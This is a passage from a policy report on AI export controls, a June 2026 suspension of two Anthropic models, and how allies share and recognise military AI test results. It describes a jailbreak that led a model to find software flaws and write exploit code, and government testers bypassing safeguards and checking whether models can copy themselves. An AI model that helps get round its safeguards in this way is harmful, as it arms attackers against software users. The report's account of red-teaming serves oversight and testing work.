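The Bureau also claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad with chips that depended on American technology. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold in Paris and wanted to give the weights to a Polish company, it would have needed an American licence and would probably not have got one, even though both countries belong to NATO and the European Union. The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would hear of this claim, let alone comply with it. Its *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) argues that such rules now extend far beyond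 the Bureau's ability to enforce them.

The Bureau placed no new restrictions on hosted use through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to another company's model. A Polish engineer could still use the best American models over the internet. On the six-level scale, the rule restricted sharing of the model but not of its outputs.

### Why most NATO members missed the top group

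Only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in the top group. The other 19 included Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Turkey. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. The top group included Ireland, which is not in NATO, and Taiwan, which has no formal alliance with the United States. Gibson Dunn's list of the bottom group includes Cyprus, an EU member.

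According to the firm, Washington did not believe that any government in the middle group had yet adopted export controls on chips and computing power like its own. The Bureau worried that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without such controls. Chips could reach China through a country with weak checks on re-export, however loyal its government was. This was mostly a judgement about security trust, and an ally could fail it even if it sent troops to every NATO operation.

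The "ecosystem" test is harder to interpret because it could refer to a country's technology industry, its politics or both. The Bureau published its criteria and its list without explaining why Ireland had passed and Poland had not, so a Polish minister who wanted to improve Poland's status would have had to guess what to change. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, because a German company that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to pass them to a Polish one.

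According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, industry, allies and experts attacked the rule as vague and hard to enforce, and said it might hold back innovation and international collaboration. The Trump administration adopted several of these complaints when it withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on companies and the damage from downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

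The complaint about being downgraded on chips was fair. Earlier American rules had concentrated on China and other countries of concern, so a Polish data centre could buy the same chips as a German one. The new quota might never have stopped a Polish purchase, but it publicly ranked Poland below Germany. The American government keeps most of its other judgements of this kind secret, which may be partly to avoid the sort of reaction this list provoked.

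### Eighteen months without a replacement

The administration promised a new rule but did not produce one for a long time. Officials stopped enforcing the old rule but did not repeal it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also decided that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Bureau was legally required to report to Congress but had not reported.

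In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule on global access to AI chips, Freifeld reported for Reuters in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). Companies would have needed American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, licences would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. Three days later it launched a programme to promote American AI exports, which the Fudan analysis treats as a separate policy.

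Controls on China mostly stayed in place during this period. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country still needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The administration had meanwhile made it easier to sell some advanced chips to approved customers in China. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, links this to President Trump's plan to take 25 per cent of the revenue.

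The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026, five months after the dispute over Anthropic's models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security restored its earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies now also need a licence, even if the chips never enter China. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely.

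The Commerce Department also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November, as Gayed (2026) reported in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. If it repealed the whole rule, the licence requirement for closed weights went too. The new rule lists countries that Washington distrusts and leaves the others alone, so Poland no longer ranks below Germany as a buyer of chips, but Britain and Japan have no published status that sets them apart from dozens of other countries.

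### The release and the order, 9–12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic gave the general public access to Fable 5 with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

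Anthropic received an order under export control law at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans.

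A ban on access by foreigners inside the United States follows from an old idea in American export law, the "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a French colleague at the next desk, the law can treat that as an export to France. The Diffusion Rule had exempted American companies from this restriction for their own staff.

Anthropic complained that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The cause emerged over the next two weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's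 Mythos* (2026).

According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea had been one of the 18 allies on the 2025 list.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If a foreign attacker could get the same help from a Chinese model, banning foreigners from Fable 5 did little to reduce that particular danger. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government both knew of the original report and could check it.

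The finding does not show whether officials were right to act on 12 June. They had a report that the safeguards had failed in one place, but they could not yet know how far the failure went. The model behind those safeguards could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product for hundreds of millions of people. That objection is stronger against a long ban than against a short one.

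### Checking the nationality of an online user

Suppose a French engineer lives in Ohio and an American accountant lives in Lyon. The order barred the engineer and allowed the accountant. A hosted service can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but filtering by location would have allowed the engineer and barred the accountant.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A bank card or an email address does not prove citizenship, and many users reach Anthropic's models through another company. That company may buy one subscription for thousands of staff, or connect a model to its own website through the API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the models through their cloud services. These customers and resellers deal with users more directly than Anthropic does, but they may never have asked about citizenship either.

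NATO's data labels also depend on nationality, but each government vouches for the officers it employs, which nobody does for the users of a public AI service. Anthropic could have collected passports, but not from every customer in one Friday evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal checks on users' nationality.

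The order against foreigners therefore also cut off the American public, which gave the US government a strong domestic reason to end it quickly. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality within an hour, Americans would have kept their access and the allies might have waited much longer.

### Britain's request and the dinner at Evian

British officials began calling contacts across the American administration to ask for an exemption, but by 15 June they had achieved little, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). A person with knowledge of the talks told Ingham that there were "security issues to consider", and officials in Washington remained wary of letting the technology leave the country.

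Britain had a good claim to be exempted. It belongs to the Five Eyes and AUKUS, the 2025 Diffusion Rule had placed it in the top group of allies, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. None of this exempted Britain automatically, because no rule then in use connected those privileges to a hosted commercial model. The AUKUS exemption applies to State Department licences for military goods, but this order came from the Commerce Department. The list of top allies existed only in the Diffusion Rule, which officials had orders to ignore, and that rule's exceptions covered chips and model weights.

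Allies also had little basis for disputing the government's reasons. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so officials who feared one could not make Fable 5 safer by trusting the British government. If they doubted one of Anthropic's partners in South Korea, the country's membership of the old top group did not guarantee that the company was safe.

Relations between Anthropic and Washington were already poor. The Department of War had ended a contract with the company that spring, and the day after the order, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, posted that events kept proving that decision right. Britain was caught in a dispute between the American government and an American company, and the dispute had little to do with Britain's own reliability.

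The G7 leaders met that week at Evian, in the French Alps. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported on 16 June that delegates had raised the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomats who spoke to Reuters. They had discussed it on the sidelines of the opening dinner, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies. Another did not expect a statement on the idea the next day, when technology was on the leaders' agenda.

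A list of partner countries would have resembled the 2025 tiers and revived the argument about who was left off. It would also have admitted every company in South Korea, including the one that worried US officials. With a list of partner companies and agencies, officials could exclude a single firm without insulting its government, but they would have to examine each company and agency.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

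Lutnick eased the ban on 26 June. In a letter to Anthropic, he wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Diplomats had used the same phrase at Evian, but Semafor reported that the partners, named in an annex to the letter, were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. European officials and other allies said they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

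The letter also dropped the nationality test for the institutions it covered, so their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, as could Anthropic's. A French citizen who worked for a listed American company therefore got the model back before the French government was promised access. This was much easier to run than the original ban, because Anthropic only had to know which institution a request came from, and employers already know who works for them.

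Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, so this practice was already spreading beyond Anthropic.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. The German broadcaster DW, citing a copy of his letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the American government. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

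Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also published four commitments to the American government, some of which extended work already under way:

- Officials get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and can test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
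- Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tells the government about them, and shares the new safeguards for testing.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It works with the government and other companies towards a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

These commitments address the complaint that Anthropic had been slow to take a warning seriously. They also give American officials a regular look at new models before foreigners can use them. The settlement gave allied governments no comparable commitment, though Anthropic hoped it might become a template for international coordination.

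Neither June letter created the scheme that the diplomats had described. The trusted partners in the 26 June letter were American, and four days later the ban was gone, so allies no longer needed an exemption. It is unclear whether governments kept discussing a permanent arrangement in private. Without one, Britain would have to make its phone calls again if Washington issued another such order.

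The end of the licence requirement did not return every foreign partner to its earlier position. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for the wider group of American and international Glasswing partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but because it had just promised to work with officials on its releases, it may consult them about foreign customers even without a legal order. That September, Britain's government testers faced new limits.

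### Misuse, theft and dependence

Washington's strongest reason to restrict a model like Mythos 5 is that it could help an attacker as much as a defender. Excluding foreigners removes many possible attackers at once, which is useful in an emergency when officials don't know how badly the safeguards have failed. It works less well as a lasting policy, because a foreign intelligence service could get past the ban with a stolen American login, while a Norwegian hospital's security team would obey it.

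Theft is a separate danger. The Bureau argued in 2025 that sending an advanced model abroad always adds some risk of theft, even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. That is a good reason to control weights strictly, but a weaker reason to stop foreigners from using a hosted service, since the weights stay on the supplier's servers. A determined user might collect enough answers to train an imitation, but a supplier can look for that pattern and close the account. The Diffusion Rule sensibly controlled weights and left hosted use open, a distinction the June order ignored.

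The allies complained mainly about their dependence on the United States. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, pointed out that a decision in another country had cut off everyone in Britain, and argued for "sovereign AI capability". The British government already had a £500 million fund for British developers, and Australia has also sought sovereign AI. National models would give these countries a fallback, but a fund of that size is unlikely to produce a rival to Mythos 5. For the most capable systems, they will probably keep depending on American companies and on what the US government allows those companies to sell.

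The allies also argued from shared defence, and this argument was stronger. The shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world, Axios reported. Even before the shutdown, no European bank had received Mythos, and the EU was asking for access to study the risks, according to Rose and colleagues. If an American bank uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used program, the repair also protects a bank in Frankfurt. But the Frankfurt bank also runs its own software, which American defenders will not be checking for flaws.

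The same is true of allied ministries and armed forces, whose networks hold American secrets. If Washington withholds a defensive model from an ally because it doubts that ally's security, the ally's networks stay easier to break into, which gives Washington more reason to doubt their security.

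## Accepting an ally's test results for military AI

An ally allowed to use a military AI system still has to decide whether it works well enough for its own forces. The supplier has usually tested the system already, and repeating every test takes time and money. A defence ministry can rely on a test it did not run only if it has technical trust in both the result and the people who produced it.

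*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim once the system is in service. An ally can hand over its evidence, but the receiving ministry has to make the argument itself because it knows best where and how its forces will use the system.

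To accept an ally's test results, a ministry needs to know that the ally tested the version the ministry is getting, in conditions like the ministry's own, and counted the errors that matter to the ministry. It also needs some reason to think that the testers were competent and free to report a failure, and a promise from the ally to tell it when the system changes.

### Five grades of test evidence

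Suppose the Estonian navy has trained a detector that distinguishes mines from rocks and scrap in sonar images of the seabed, and Portugal wants to use it. Estonia can offer five grades of evidence, listed here roughly from least to most revealing.

| What Estonia shares | What Portugal can do with it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate that the detector passed | Rely on Estonia's judgement | Little beyond the detector's existence and approved use |
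| A summary score | Compare the detector with others and make a rough forecast | How often the detector fails overall |
| Full results, including failures | Learn which mines and seabeds defeat it | How to evade it |
| The test data, meaning the sonar images and correct answers | Check the answers and judge whether the test resembles Portuguese waters | What Estonia's sonar can see, and where it has been looking |
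| A chance to rerun the test on the detector | Measure how it performs on Portuguese images | The detector's behaviour on any input Portugal chooses, and its weights if Estonia hands over a copy |

The step from a summary score to full results may be the hardest for Estonia, because an enemy with the list of failures would know where to lay its mines. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Stanley-Lockman (2021) expects some allies to withhold test data for this reason. She suggests that countries decide beforehand which parts of their testing they are most willing to exchange. American officials withhold information about a weapon's vulnerabilities until after a sale, so a buyer may get some of the most useful results only after it has committed to the purchase.

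Portugal could rerun the test without having the detector. It could send its own sonar images to Estonia and get the detector's results back, but then Estonia would learn about Portugal's waters and sonar. It could also send staff to watch a trial at an Estonian range, which would protect both countries' files but tell Portugal less about how well the detector works off its own coast.

### One detector in two seas

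In Estonia's test, the detector finds 95 per cent of the mines and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless objects. One in five objects in the test area is a mine, so every 10,000 objects include 2,000 mines and 8,000 harmless objects. The detector flags 1,900 of the mines and 400 of the harmless objects, so about 83 per cent of its 2,300 alarms are correct.

Off Portugal, one object in a hundred is a mine. Out of 10,000 objects, the detector flags 95 of the 100 mines and 495 of the 9,900 harmless objects. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are correct. The detector works as well as before, but these waters contain far more harmless objects for every mine.

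If *p* is the share of objects that are mines, the share of alarms that are correct is:

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

When 5 per cent of objects are mines, half the alarms are correct. For 83 per cent of alarms to be correct in Portugal, as in Estonia, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

A summary score can hide all of this. The detector classifies 95 per cent of objects correctly in both seas, so Estonia could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. Estonia could also truthfully report that 83 per cent of its alarms were correct, but that would mislead Portugal even more. Portuguese divers who expected most alarms to be mines would find that only one in six was, and might stop taking the alarms seriously. Estonia could prevent this by giving the two error rates separately. Portugal could then use its own estimate of how common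 mines are to calculate what share of alarms would be correct in its waters, and Estonia would reveal only a little more than with a single score.

The calculation assumes that the two error rates are the same off Portugal, but the rocks there may look more like mines, or the water may blur the images. Stanley-Lockman points out that testers can validate a deep learning system only for the context in which they assess it. If Estonia's full results cover seabeds like Portugal's, Portugal can use them to estimate the difference. Otherwise, it needs to rerun the test on its own images. The rerun would have to be large, because if one object in a hundred is a mine, it would take about 10,000 objects to include 100 mines. Portugal could lay dummy mines to speed this up, but the test might then mainly measure how well the detector finds dummies instead of real mines.

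### How air forces recognise each other's regulators

Military aviation has faced this problem for longer. European Union aviation safety rules exempt military aircraft, so each member state developed its own rules for deciding whether these aircraft are safe to fly. The European Defence Agency, an EU body, describes these separate national rules as one of the main causes of delay and extra cost in multinational aircraft programmes.

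European governments reduce duplication through recognition, in which one country's airworthiness authority assesses another's and may then accept its work. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025) sets out the usual process. The assessors examine the authority itself, including its legal powers, rules, staff and procedures, rather than any particular aircraft. If the two countries also want to reuse each other's certificates, they draw up a separate list of the aircraft, products and documents they will accept.

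The authority under assessment first answers a long questionnaire based on international civil aviation safety goals. The assessors study the answers, visit to check them, record any goals the authority has not met and write a report. If they are satisfied, their country issues a certificate of recognition. The recognised authority must then report significant changes, such as new regulations or a serious loss of qualified staff. The agency recommends a review about every four years.

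The assessors do not judge whether the other country's technical certification code is sound. The agency explains that this would take months, and the participating countries agreed on three or four days. Each country also remains responsible for its own aircraft and cannot hold a foreign authority liable if it relies on that authority's certificate.

Australia has written its trust tiers down. DASA's *Recognition of other Aviation Authorities*, guidance from the country's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, describes three:

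- At Tier 1, DASA accepts that a foreign authority is competent in its own country, after a review of its answers to about 200 questions. This can help a commander decide whether Australians may fly on that country's aircraft.
- At Tier 2, DASA accepts particular kinds of approval from the authority, such as those for aircraft design or maintenance, and may attach conditions.
- At Tier 3, the Australian unit or company that wants to use a foreign approval checks that it suits the case at hand.

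The Tier 3 check is the aviation equivalent of Portugal's calculation. DASA's *Leveraging Prior Certification* requires applicants to compare the aircraft's configuration, role and environment under the foreign certificate with those planned in Australia. If they differ materially, the applicant can change the design, produce more evidence or change the plan. DASA may ask to see the evidence behind the foreign certificate. It does not accept a risk just because another military authority did, since that authority was considering its own circumstances.

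For some spare parts, however, DASA accepts a foreign release certificate with no more checks than it requires for an Australian one, according to its *Aviation Authority Recognition*. Defence ministries could sensibly do the same with AI. They could accept an ally's certificate on trust for a program that sorts maintenance records, but require the tests to be rerun for one that detects mines.

### Who recognises whom, and what it has saved

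The military aviation authorities of Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, the partners in the Typhoon fighter programme, assessed one another in 2015. A British government article, *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016), describes three-day visits "almost entirely filled with PowerPoint presentations". The British visitors found that Spain's authority relied on a separate public institute for technical expertise, and that the Spanish air force kept the aircraft register. The four authorities signed their certificates in January 2016, about a year after they began. These countries already shared an aircraft, so countries with less in common would probably need longer.

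The UK MAA's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026) lists the regulators in 13 countries that Britain's Military Aviation Authority recognised in August 2026. Britain recognises Germany's authority for both maintenance and aircraft certification, but Norway's only for maintenance. It recognises the US Army, Navy and Air Force separately because they use different rules, as AEROSPACE's *Harmonising airworthiness* (2015) explains. Portugal recognises the British authority, but Britain has not assessed Portugal's because it has no current need to, so a country's absence from the list is not evidence of distrust. Recognition can also expire, and five of the 16 entries were due to do so by the end of November unless Britain renewed them.

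The best-known estimate of the savings comes from the European Defence Agency's pamphlet *Military Airworthiness*. It cites a study that projected harmonised certification could save at least 10 per cent of a programme's cost and up to half its length during development. These figures do not measure what recognition has achieved.

The Typhoon partners have more direct evidence. After the 2016 agreement, manufacturers could approve minor design changes themselves, and the other nations could rely on those approvals. *Benefits of Mutual Recognition in support of the Typhoon programme* (Robinson, 2016) reported six changes approved this way in the first months and expected about 70 a year. Italy and Spain had also accepted British certification evidence for one upgrade. Robinson, who worked for the British authority, still warned that recognition was no "silver bullet", because the regulator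 accepting the evidence must reach its own required level of assurance. He gave no figure for the money or time saved.

The Dutch defence minister was more enthusiastic in *Speech Minister Brekelmans Defence at EDA Military Airworthiness Conference* (Brekelmans, 2025). He described the transfer of Dutch F-16s to Ukraine and Romania, which required three authorities to coordinate the paperwork, and said that common European rules had "dramatically reduced" the burden. He gave no figure either. Simmons (2026) notes in *A Common Language for Military Airworthiness* that the total saving is hard to estimate because no authoritative public count of completed recognitions exists. Simmons runs a consultancy in this field and has an interest in promoting common rules, but this admission does not help his case.

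### Testing models that keep changing

The airworthiness model could work well for a detector that stays the same until its engineers retrain it. Portugal could assess Estonia's testing body, check that the conditions match, and accept the body's results for a numbered version of the detector. Frequent updates would not necessarily prevent this, since the Typhoon partners expected to handle dozens of minor changes a year.

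Minor changes are harder to identify in a neural network than in an aircraft. An engineer who replaces a bracket on an aircraft can usually work out which other parts it affects. Retraining can alter weights throughout a model, and a detector that gets better at finding mines in sand may get worse in mud. Estonia would have to rerun the whole test after each update and send Portugal the new results. This is fairly inexpensive for a detector, although engineers who use the same test images too often may start designing the detector to do well on those images.

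AI projects and recognition agreements also run on different schedules. In January, the Department of War (2026) ordered monthly progress demonstrations for its leading AI projects, with a first demonstration by intended users within six months. A recognition agreement with a review every four years could outlast several generations of a model. That would be acceptable if the ally's testing methods stayed sound as its models changed, but new kinds of model may need new methods.

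AI agents pose a more serious problem. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools and often storing information for later. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which is meant to have agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. These include the assumptions that a system behaves repeatably and that its connections to other systems are fixed.

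An agent that stores memories may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. It may also use a tool or delegate to another agent that was not available when testers certified it. Errors can build up because each output becomes the input to the next step. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

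The airworthiness analogy fails here because a recognised aviation authority tells its partners about significant changes, whereas nobody may notice that an agent has changed. Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims if their methods mature, for example about how well an agent performs a tightly defined mission or how much its behaviour varies between runs. They recommend that test evidence have expiry conditions and that someone be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also expect some evidence to come only from monitoring the agent in service, which makes the decision to field it a continuing one.

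For an ally, that would mean receiving monitoring reports for as long as it relied on the supplier's evidence. Unlike a one-off certificate, those reports could expose the supplier's current operations. Richard and colleagues reviewed testing methods but did not test agents themselves. They also excluded ordinary classifiers, so their doubts do not apply directly to Estonia's detector.

They also describe frontier AI testing as largely ad hoc, with little basis in standards or engineering principles. Aviation assessors can finish a visit in three or four days partly because they do not examine the certification code. An AI assessor would have much less reason to accept an ally's testing methods without examining them, and might have to do the months of work that aviation assessors avoid.

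### Test agreements and joint trials

Stanley-Lockman concluded in August 2021 that testing was "an important, but underrepresented, feature of military AI cooperation". She argued that the Pentagon could start with agreements it already had. The United States had test and evaluation agreements with Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and a joint one with its Five Eyes partners. It had also begun negotiating one with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

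Under these agreements, partners can pay to use each other's test sites, transfer equipment, exchange test data and post staff to each other's facilities. An Estonian detector could be tested at an ally's range under such an agreement, without either country building a new one, but Estonia, Japan, South Korea and India were not on the 2021 list. The agreements give countries a legal way to share results, but each country still decides whether to rely on them. The Pentagon often prefers to run its own tests. Over 40 years, 280 projects in its programme for testing allies' equipment led to purchases.

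The Five Eyes also test software together through the Technical Cooperation Program, their organisation for joint defence research. In November 2018 they held a trial in Australia with 450 personnel, including more than 100 engineers. They tested control software meant to let one operator direct 17 uncrewed vehicles. The software's components came from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Because the engineers built and tested the software together, none of the countries had to rely entirely on a partner's report. Stanley-Lockman does not report how well the software performed. The programme was also sponsoring a three-year AI project on trustworthiness, international law and the move from research into service.

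Allies have done more joint testing since her study. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* reports that allied operators took part in DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment with AI that supports battle management decisions. The AUKUS countries have also held joint trials, and British government testers have examined American commercial models before release. In most of these cases, allies took part in the test rather than accepting the result of one they did not attend. No defence ministry appears to have announced a recognition scheme for military AI like the one for airworthiness.

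### The AI Partnership for Defense

The AI Partnership for Defense, the largest American-led forum on military AI, deals mainly with policy and practice. It first met online on 15 and 16 September 2020. Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists 13 participants: the United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined by August 2021. Stanley-Lockman saw the forum's informality as an advantage because it could include countries outside the formal test agreements, such as Japan and Singapore. She also found that members had discussed policies and procedures more than technical ways to exchange data.

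It is unclear whether the partnership still meets. It held its first in-person meeting in October 2024, on responsible AI, according to *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), a notice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The latest meeting with a public notice appears to be the eleventh, on 25 June 2025, when representatives of 16 defence institutions discussed uses of AI. The CDAO (2025) mentions presentations on successes, challenges and prototypes, but no exchange of test results. That August, the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief. It has since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, according to the trade site Soldier Systems. The partnership has not announced a common test or an agreement among its members to accept one another's results.

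### NATO's unfinished certification standard

In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a common certification standard for responsible AI. The standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions show that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. NATO does not appear to have announced that the standard is finished.

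Even a finished standard might not help one member rely on another's tests. In its plan for the board, NATO requires its own bodies to comply with the standard, while member governments "may choose" to use the board's toolkits. Under its AI strategy, NATO expects systems to be tested throughout their lives, using its own certification procedures, national ones or both. Two countries' classifiers could both meet a standard for responsible AI and still differ widely in how often they are right. To compare them, officers would need results from both on the same test.

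## British testing of unreleased American models

British officials often test American AI models before the companies release them. The AI Security Institute in London puts its own questions to a model, tries to break its safeguards, and produces assurance data, while the company keeps the weights. Britain therefore depends less on other people's test results than Portugal would with Estonia's mine detector. Few allied governments have this much access to unreleased models. But the companies grant it voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to delay Britain's access.

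### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak set up the British institute as prime minister in November 2023. "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework," he said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department.

The United States opened its own AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, inside the Commerce Department, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes how President Biden divided the American testing work in October 2024. The institute would run voluntary, unclassified tests, and other agencies would run classified ones. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy would also provide the institute with expertise.

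Neither institute began as a regulator, so neither could demand a model. Companies may be more open with a body that cannot fine them, but they can also refuse it access. In 2024 the leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body" details too sensitive to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the wording allowed them to share these details with the British government but did not require it.

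### What the testers receive

A model should refuse to tell a customer how to grow a dangerous virus, but a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked once, not whether the model could have answered correctly. Testers therefore sometimes ask for a version with reduced safeguards, so they can measure how much the model could help someone who bypassed them. They use the normal version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass. If the developer also explains how the safeguards work, the testers can start with the likely weak points.

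Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the British and American institutes in this way in 2025. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the British institute said the developers provided "deep system access". The institute said the work was meant to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute uses this access. It compares models with PhD-level experts on planning laboratory work in chemistry and biology, and tests whether the models can speed up AI research or copy themselves to other computers. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. Even so, the institute found weaknesses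 in every system it tested.

A model with reduced safeguards is also the version an attacker would most like to reach, so a government that allows foreign testing must trust the testers to keep it secure. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study by the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how adversaries might exploit outside testers' access. Pistillo and Stix believed in 2024 that the British testing institute probably marked developers' information "official-sensitive-commercial", which is within the lowest of Britain's three classification levels. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the testing institute's chief scientist, said in October 2026 that the developers themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

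### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, agreeing to share more information and to seek similar partnerships with other countries. Britain soon reached agreements with Canada and Singapore.

In one of the first known exchanges, the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, and passed the results to its American counterpart under the memorandum. At the time, Britain had something to offer in exchange because its institute was already testing models while the American one was still getting started.

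Later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each institute ran its own tests of biology, hacking and software development, and compared the scores with those of earlier models. American testers bypassed most of the safeguards they tested on Sonnet. On most tests, o1 did about as well as the earlier models, though it solved some cryptography problems that they had not.

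Together, the institutes tested more than either could have alone. But neither set out to repeat the other's tests, so the exercise could not show whether American and British testers would have reached the same result.

### Whether two governments' testers agree

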